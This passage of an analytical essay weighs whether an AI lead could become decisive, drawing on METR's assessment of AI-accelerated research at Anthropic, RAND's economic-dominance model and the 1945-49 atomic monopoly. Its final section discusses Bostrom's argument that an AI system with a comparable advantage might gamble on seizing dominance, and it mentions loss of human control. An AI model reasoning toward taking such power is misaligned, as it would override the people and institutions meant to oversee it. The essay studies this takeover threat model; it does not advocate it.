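2. AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster rate.
4. The system approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

If a follower goes through the same phases a few months later, the ratio between the two systems grows during the second phase, stays constant during the third and shrinks during the fourth. The leader's advantage would be temporary even if the follower never shortened the delay. That gives the leader a limited time to stop its rivals and a reason to act before it runs out. However, Ord notes that an ascent could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, so two projects with different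 starting systems could end up at different levels.

### What an outside investigation found at Anthropic

The companies' own measurements show AI doing a larger share of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The figure also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work and contribute little to the parts that matter most.

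OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong.

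METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published it on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews. They examined benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released and records of computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

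METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

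Some people who follow the field closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR was confident that Anthropic's progress had not accelerated because it was buying computers faster, since the growth in its training compute had not accelerated. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI alone had taken Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old speed. METR was less sure about late 2025, when it thought other causes had probably played a large part.

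### Why 12 times faster at work became about twice as fast

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

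Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave the polls very little weight because people had answered them quickly and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The two gains can differ greatly. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, which is 1.8 times as fast. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its work divides up like this, but the example shows that a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true.

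The answers themselves may also be unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The case for a doubling of pace therefore rests mainly on the benchmark scores, and the interviews and surveys provide weaker support.

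The benchmark scores come from tasks that a computer can easily check, and models may improve faster on those than on the rest of research. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR's estimates of the later rate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on which reasonable choices it made in the analysis.

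Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had written a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Outsiders can check some of the argument using benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR about most of the rest. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

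METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no sign of one that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. This is the best evidence so far against the objection about computing power, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

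Even a true doubling of pace would be weak evidence about r, because the calculation with r assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. At Anthropic, people were still in charge, AI was mostly assisting them, and the stock of computers was growing. A company that hands more and more work to AI will speed up during the handover even if r is 0.5, and may slow down again once there is nothing left to hand over. More generally, Ord points out that unless growth is assumed to follow his simple equation, no finite record of past returns can show whether a process will explode. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but compatible with a curve that never reaches infinity.

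Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that he thought an intelligence explosion from self-improvement was credible but probably would not happen (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). METR's findings, published four months later, seem to make the first part of such an explosion more likely, but they do not affect most of his reasons for doubt.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

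When a company doubles its pace, its lead can grow or shrink, depending on how fast its rivals move. Suppose a rival is six months behind while both companies move at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its speed. The table shows the capability gap a year later, in months of progress at the original pace, and the time lead, in calendar months.

| When the rival doubles its speed | Capability gap | Time lead |
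| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18 months | 18 months |
| Six months after the leader | 12 months | 6 months |
| On the same day as the leader | 6 months | 3 months |

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show which row is closest to the truth. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The other developers could be accelerating less, but Bot Mutiny reports two other interpretations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Both concern how well the index compares models from different companies, which researchers would have to establish before they could estimate the lead reliably.

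Other companies do claim to be speeding up. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. In November, according to the same newsletter, OpenAI gave one of its models a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Remarks to investors are weaker evidence than an audit, and a company might call itself faster for many reasons. Still, if all three claims are even roughly right, the first row of the table is the least likely.

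The size of the speed-up also matters. Doubling the pace of research would cut a doubling time from a year to six months. If a follower stayed exactly three months behind, the gap would widen from 1.19-fold to 1.41-fold, far smaller than the 8-fold gap that monthly doublings would produce. A 1.41-fold lead would probably not let one company dictate to another, let alone to a state.

Anthropic seems to believe that its methods would help others. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, called the causes of the speed-up "commercially sensitive" and wrote that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, at least some rivals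 do not yet know everything that Anthropic is doing, but they could copy it if they found out, by imitation, hiring or theft. The advantage may therefore last only while the methods stay secret.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

Most comparisons between companies use publicly available models, so they date each system from its release, when the company may already have had it for months. Anthropic gave METR data on three recent internal models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its report, Model 2 was at least three months old and still unreleased. A rival whose public model matched Anthropic's best public model in early November could therefore have been level with Anthropic or several months behind.

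The hidden models change the measured trend as well as the ranking. They make it hard to maintain that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate of progress. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 partly by adding newer models that were not yet on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's later report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, but that report covers public models and so does not show how hidden ones affect the trend.

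The same caution applies to the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone may download and run. That lag measures how long the public waits for a free equivalent of a model it can already rent, not how far developers of open models are behind the systems a leading company currently uses for its research. The public ranking may also be wrong about which company leads, because a rival may be holding back a better model.

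Anthropic disclosed less to the public than to METR about how much AI had sped up its research. In August, it told the public that the speed-up was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

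The distinction matters because Anthropic had set thresholds at which it would take extra precautions as AI sped up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival or a government that relied on the public report would probably have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. In a race, some of them would respond to that uncertainty by assuming the worst.

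### Why a short lead today does not settle the matter

The winner-take-all argument is about a later stage, when AI systems can do the most important research without people. Anthropic had not reached that stage by October 2026. Its staff told METR that research was speeding up mainly through AI assistance, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Believers and sceptics would both expect a small lead before this stage, so it is weak evidence for either side.

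Some forecasters think the stage is close. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports new predictions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" from around 2030 to 2027. The group's members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single influence on them, so their predictions are not independent support for its findings. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did, which is a reason to take the surprise seriously but also shows how poorly people have predicted this.

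If companies reach that stage, when each one gets there and its generation time will matter more than its place in today's rankings. Suppose the leader starts three months before its nearest rival and each round of research improves its system by 10%. If a round takes three months, the leader completes one before the rival begins, and is 10% ahead. If a round takes a week, it completes thirteen and is about 3.5 times as capable. Outsiders can currently only guess at companies' generation times. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report them, particularly for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

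## RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

A leader might also pull away without an intelligence explosion. It could sell access to its AI system, learn from its customers, and spend the income on computers that its rivals cannot afford. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, presents a mathematical model of when such a lead grows and when it fades. The leader and follower in the model are two countries or blocs of countries, not two companies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage (DEA) if its lead keeps growing in this way and no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance.

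### Gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three main gaps. The technology gap, T, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, D, is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap, H, is how much more equipment it has for running AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal and 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, which turns a tenfold advantage into a hundredfold one.

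The leader begins with a temporary head start. After it ends, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change like this, with Y as the income gap:

dT/dt = λT × T + β × D

dD/dt = λD × D + ρ × T

dH/dt = λH × H + μ × Y

The three λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's methods. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware.

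Only λT can be positive in Sytsma's simulations. When it is, a technology gap widens by itself because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. λT describes whether one side gets further ahead, while the returns parameter r in the previous section describes whether progress accelerates.

Income depends on technology, deployment and a fourth gap, K, in ordinary capital such as factories and machines:

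Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

If investors respond quickly, K rises to equal Y, and the income gap is T + D. If they respond slowly, K lags behind and the gap takes longer to open up.

Hardware may also run short. A country learns only from the AI it actually runs, so when hardware is short, H replaces D in the equations for technology and income, and the shortage slows the growth of D. The model has four cases, which combine fast or slow capital with plentiful or scarce hardware.

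### When a lead grows

Suppose hardware is plentiful, T and D are equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.1, feedback adds back 10% a year and the gaps still close. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by 10% a year. More generally, when λT and λD are negative, the gaps widen if

β × ρ > λT × λD

Slow capital leaves this condition unchanged. It delays the effect on income, but the loop between technology and deployment carries on regardless. If hardware is scarce, the loop has to pass through income and investment, and the gaps widen if

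β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)

Slow capital doesn't rescue the follower here either, since crossing this threshold still makes the gaps widen.

A hardware shortage can determine whether the gaps widen or close. In an example that Sytsma calls the "stable gap", all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, β × ρ is 0.08, above the threshold of 0.0225, so the gaps widen. With scarce hardware, β × μ is 0.01, below the 0.015 needed for the gaps to widen, so they slowly close.

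Another example, the "development flywheel", is meant to show that a leader can pull away even when its technology leaks quickly. All three λ terms are −0.2 and the leader's AI is no more productive than a person, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. In the contrasting "scaling wall", the λ terms are −0.25 and the feedbacks are weak (β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01). Both examples have fast capital and begin with the same six-month head start, during which each gap receives a push of 0.5 a year. Solving the equations gives roughly these incomes for the leader, as a multiple of the follower's:

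| Time since the start | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 19 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | about 1 million | 1.0 |

(The calculation ends the head start abruptly. Sytsma lets it fade, which would make the gaps somewhat larger.)

In the flywheel example, hardware is scarce almost from the beginning because demand for the leader's AI grows faster than the leader can build data centres. The income gap takes about 13 years to reach 100-fold, compared with less than three and a half years if hardware were unlimited.

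The millionfold gap in the last row is a reason not to take the model literally over long periods. Its feedbacks keep the same strength however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would level off at a very large size.

### What 4,000 simulated races showed

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the rest. He labeled a run "DEA-100" if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two economies start out equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for the whole period to reach that ratio.

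The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs, and 51% (2,024 runs) became DEA-100s. The other 28% diverged without reaching that threshold. These runs still count as decisive economic advantages under the model's stability test, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call dominance.

With fast capital, 46% of runs became DEA-100s after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. With slow capital, the figures were 39% and 58%. The share of runs in which the gaps closed stayed near 20% throughout. This stability comes mostly from the model's equations, in which the head start affects how large the gaps are and the feedbacks determine whether they grow.

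A head start in this model is a period during which the leader gets an extra push, which is different from being ahead by some amount of time. At the strongest setting, a two-year push would by itself make the leader about seven times as good in each respect. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that over the past year various evaluations have consistently found Chinese models months behind American ones. We can't tell from that which of the simulated head starts is closest to the real one.

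An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 DEA-100s, or 96%. In 80 of the other 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two the cause was the loop between technology and deployment alone. These figures depend heavily on how Sytsma chose λT. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs, or about 2,500, would have assumed an explosion from the outset. On that basis, about 78% of the runs with an explosion became DEA-100s, as did 5% to 6% of those without one. Someone who gave an explosion only a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would expect a DEA-100 about 13% of the time, rather than 51%.

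Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. Within the model, there is good support for the claim that it is not necessary. About 650 of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion still diverged, since all of the roughly 840 runs in which the gaps closed must have had a negative λT. Most of the 650 diverged slowly, so only 82 reached the 100-fold threshold.

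The model shows only that an explosion is sufficient for lasting dominance if the leader can keep much of the extra speed to itself. To set the top of the range for λT, Sytsma supposed that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that only the leader automates it, and that the follower can't gain a quarter of the extra speed. If both sides automated their research at about the same time, or the follower quickly copied the leader's methods, progress could explode while λT stayed negative. Kokotajlo's correction also depended on whether the leader could keep much of the extra speed to itself.

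The DEA-100s with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold threshold, and those without one tended to take longer. Even ten years is much longer than the takeoffs of days or months in Bostrom's argument.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma then reran the DEA-100s to see whether the follower could have prevented them by acting once the leader was five times as rich. He tested two strategies. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains for its data centres. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each strategy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

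| Strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without an explosion. The leader then depends on the loop through income, hardware and learning, and denial weakens several parts of that loop at once. In the flywheel example, strong denial would cut the growth of the log income gap from about 15% a year to less than 1%, leaving the leader roughly five times as rich as the follower. But it is odd to call an advantage decisive when the follower could usually have stopped it from becoming extreme. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

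The tested policies do poorly with an explosion partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λT by 0.06, but the simulations include values as high as 0.50, so λT usually stays positive and the technology gap remains self-reinforcing. Sytsma did not test a policy that helps the follower obtain the leader's research methods, which might lower λT much more.

Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. Strong denial then prevents about 25% of the DEA-100s if it begins early, but that share falls quickly as the follower waits. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. That seems right for explosions, but without one, strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold mark it prevents 93%, compared with 30% for weak denial.

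The follower may not have these options. Denial works only if the follower controls something the leader needs and cannot easily replace, and a country that is behind in technology, deployment and hardware may control very few such things.

### If people still matter, or the AI fails

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a country can keep expanding its workforce by running more AI. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace another. If AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do, 10% more AI adds about 9% to effective labour under perfect substitution, but about 7.5% if σ is 2. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing of a decisive economic advantage but would not necessarily prevent one.

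This is convincing only if σ is above 1. If it is 0.5, the same 10% adds about 1%, and effective labour has a fixed ceiling however much AI the country runs. This might happen if production still needed people for some essential tasks, such as repairs or decisions that a human must legally make. The leader could still gain from better technology, but running more AI would add little to its income, which would weaken the loop in which income pays for more hardware.

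The model also assumes that AI systems work reliably, that nobody misuses them, and that they stay under human control. If they were unreliable, better technology would increase their use less, so ρ would be lower. A loss of control would be a more basic problem, because the country that owned the computers might no longer benefit from them.

The two economies also have no allies and no explicit trade in goods or services. In reality, a follower could rent the leader's AI, as many countries do now, and become richer by using it. This would shrink the deployment gap, though it would also send the leader money to reinvest. There are so many possible effects that it is hard to say which way the omission biases the results.

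### Inventing AI first or using it most widely

Sytsma never gives the follower a head start in anything, but a country with weaker AI systems might use them more widely than the leader uses its own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls this ability diffusion capacity and argues that it is critical to economic growth. In a paper quoted in ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI*, he argues that a rising power with a "diffusion deficit" (strong at innovation but weak at spreading it) is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest, while a country with the opposite profile is more likely to. In the RAND model, D would be negative if the follower used AI more widely, and β × D would then help it close the technology gap.

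Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply similar reasoning to military strength. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has many uses, and depends on changes in other technologies. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and most of the benefit came later, when they reorganised to give each machine its own motor. Military use of electricity also took decades to spread. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to support the many other military uses. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

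This evidence counts against the idea that the first country to build AGI automatically wins, but it less clearly shows that leads fade. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries that fall behind in a general-purpose technology will not necessarily catch up, since a strong industrial base helps a country with every new application. That resembles Sytsma's slower route to dominance, except that the winner might not be the country that invented the technology.

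It is disputed whether the United States or China is better at spreading AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026), more than 600 million people in China were using generative AI by December 2025, up 142% in a year, and one analyst described them as "real-time testers at scale". Yet Qian finds Chinese models behind American ones. If China does use AI more widely, either a country learns less from use than the higher values of β imply, or American advantages in other areas outweigh what China learns.

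Counting users may also overstate how much an economy depends on AI. A *Foreign Affairs* article, reposted in Russian by Minval Politika, argues that the United States leads in adoption. It reports that American companies are on average more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and that small Chinese hospitals that tried the DeepSeek model lacked the information systems to supply it with data. If this is right, the United States is ahead in both invention and use, like the leader in Sytsma's model. But Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence to narrow them down, so even then nobody could say whether the lead would grow.

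### Why wealth is not yet the power to forbid rivals

With a 100-fold income gap, a leader that spent 10% of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year. The follower could not match this, but it might not need to. The model tracks only the gaps between the two sides, so a follower that falls further behind may still be growing. If the cost of building a given AI system keeps falling, the follower could eventually afford the system that the leader has today. To prevent this, the leader would have to find the follower's project and stop it.

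Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance" and leaves open whether it would lead to military or political dominance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. A much poorer state can still have working nuclear weapons that it built before the economic gap opened.

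Other RAND researchers worry more about what governments will do if they expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this expectation would itself endanger the United States, and they recommend deterrence and greater resilience instead. RAND has also analysed the choice between racing and cooperating as a prisoner's dilemma. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower facing an intelligence explosion typically has about ten years before the gap reaches 100-fold. The follower could use that time to build weapons and find allies, neither of which the model includes.

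## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the United States neither attacked the Soviet bomb project nor threatened to. This is the closest historical test of steps 3 and 4, which concern whether a lead in a new technology gives enough power to override a rival and whether the leader uses that power.

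### A weapon in short supply

The monopoly began with two bombs. In 1993 the Energy Secretary released official figures for the early stockpile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The table compares these Department of Energy (1993) figures with the higher ones in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.

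| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in kilotons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The United States had very few atomic bombs for the first half of its monopoly. By the official count, the stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army Air Forces asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile first exceeded the lower number in 1949 and the higher one in 1952. Not all of the early bombs were ready for use. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven, none of them fully assembled.

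The bombs also had to travel by aeroplane. The first American plan for a war against the Soviet Union, Pincher, relied on advance bases in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In 1947 a writer in an air force journal proposed that bomber crews fly one-way missions. In September 1948, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), military leaders told President Truman that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. The B-29 was slower than the new jet fighters, and one commenter on the LessWrong essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* doubted that a single bomb would have got through. That is probably too pessimistic, since the Soviet air force had a very long border to guard, but planners could not count on most of the bombers arriving.

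The Soviet Union could hit back without nuclear weapons. According to American studies from the time, which Gentile summarises, its army could easily overrun large parts of Western Europe. Western intelligence estimated that it had about 175 divisions, although many were well below full strength. If the United States had attacked, it might therefore have lost the allies it wanted to protect.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

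The United States tried to use an international agreement to prevent a nuclear rival. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international agency take control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none could block its own punishment. In return, the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

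Stalin could see that the Soviet Union and its allies would lose most votes in both the Security Council and the General Assembly, and he rejected the plan. It also favoured the United States by letting it keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet counter-proposal was to ban and destroy all existing bombs first. Baruch attached no threat to his offer, so its failure doesn't show whether an ultimatum would have worked. But the monopoly did not frighten Stalin into accepting terms he disliked or stop him from blockading Berlin in 1948.

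Soviet spies shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the laboratory that designed the American bomb, passed details of the plutonium weapon to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, has estimated that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the spies seem to have saved it about two years. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought the most valuable secret was which of the war's many superweapon projects would work, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that. Another pointed out that the slowest step was producing the nuclear material, which requires an enormous industrial effort. A stolen design could not remove that delay. A thief who copied a finished AI system would need only enough computers to run it, so theft could end a monopoly on AI much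 faster.

American officials did not know how long their monopoly would last. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. Other planners expected it to take ten or twenty years, and officials who believed them had little reason to hurry.

### The case for striking first

Some prominent people wanted the United States to act before the monopoly ended. The mathematician John von Neumann believed that a Soviet nuclear arsenal would make war inevitable, and that an early attack would be less destructive than a later one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

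Gentile finds considerable sympathy among military leaders for striking first, but much of it did not concern using the monopoly to stop a rival from building a bomb. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an official evaluation board headed by the physicist Karl Compton recommended that the armed forces prepare to attack before an enemy could inflict significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, marked these passages for Truman and told him that the decision was political. A country could adopt this policy and still let its rival build a bomb, because it would attack only when it saw an attack coming. Two of the best-known advocates of preventive war spoke in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, Secretary of the Navy, said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil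 Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

Historians disagree about how strong the impulse was. Marc Trachtenberg argues that it was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised. Two of the reviewers in a forum published by H-Diplo, a discussion network for diplomatic historians, thought he overstated its strength.

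However strong the case for preventive war was, it needed Truman's approval, and he wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Wellerstein describes a meeting in July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, at which Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked for custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had held since 1947. The Joint Chiefs and the secretaries of all three services supported the request. Truman refused it, after telling them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He did not rule out using it. That September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but would make it if necessary.

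Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman's experience of 1945 was the main reason nobody has used atomic bombs since. If so, American restraint depended heavily on one man's conscience, and a different president might have been easier to persuade to use the bomb.

### Whether the advantage was decisive

Bostrom suggests that the United States may have held a decisive military advantage in these years, or could have gained one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. The original essay in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* likewise guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive, though a two-year lead would not. On this reading, the United States had the power but chose not to use it.

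The strongest evidence on the other side is the Harmon Report, a military study of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, which the Joint Chiefs received in 1949. It estimated that 30% to 40% of Soviet industry would be destroyed, and warned that the attack might unite the population and make people more willing to fight. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few cities would only have encouraged Stalin to take the rest of Europe.

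The United States might have stopped the Soviet bomb by destroying the right factories and laboratories, without defeating the Soviet Union. But much of the programme was in secret locations, so the United States would have had to find them first or frighten Stalin into admitting inspectors.

While the Soviet bomb was still years away, the United States had too few bombs to do much about it, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had tested its own. In 1950 the American stockpile was far larger than the Soviet one, so the American lead was probably more useful just after the monopoly ended than during most of it. By then an attack could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb, but it might have prevented a large Soviet arsenal.

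This makes it hard to believe that the advantage was decisive before 1948. After that it is less clear, and depends partly on how many deaths and lost allies the United States would have accepted. The stockpile may have been small partly because the United States wasn't trying to dominate the world. A government determined to do so would presumably have put more effort into building bombs in 1946, so the size of the stockpile doesn't settle the question.

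For the same reason, the case is weaker evidence against step 4 than it first appears. The United States held back when an attack would have been terrible and might have failed. Truman's objections suggest he would have been very reluctant even if an attack had been more likely to succeed, but he never faced that choice.

### Whether an AI system would hold back too

Bostrom thinks an AI system with an advantage comparable to the American atomic monopoly would be more likely to use it. His first reason is that people and states usually value each additional unit of wealth or territory less than the last, so they avoid gambling everything they have. An AI system might value every unit equally, which would make it more willing to take that risk.

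Suppose an agent can bet everything on a chance p of doubling its resources. If the value it places on resources is proportional to their amount, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1, so when p is above 50%. If value rises with the square root of resources, doubling them multiplies their value by 1.41, and p must be above 71%. If doubling adds only 10% to the value, p must be above 91%. Bostrom's examples are a 50% chance of doubling one's capital and a 10% chance of expanding one's territory tenfold. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent to these bets, because the expected gain equals the expected loss. That agent would accept slightly better odds, but most governments would still refuse.

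This shows how an AI system could be bolder than a state, but whether it would be depends on its values. Von Neumann wanted to attack because he thought waiting was riskier, and even a cautious AI system might reason the same way about a rival that was catching up.

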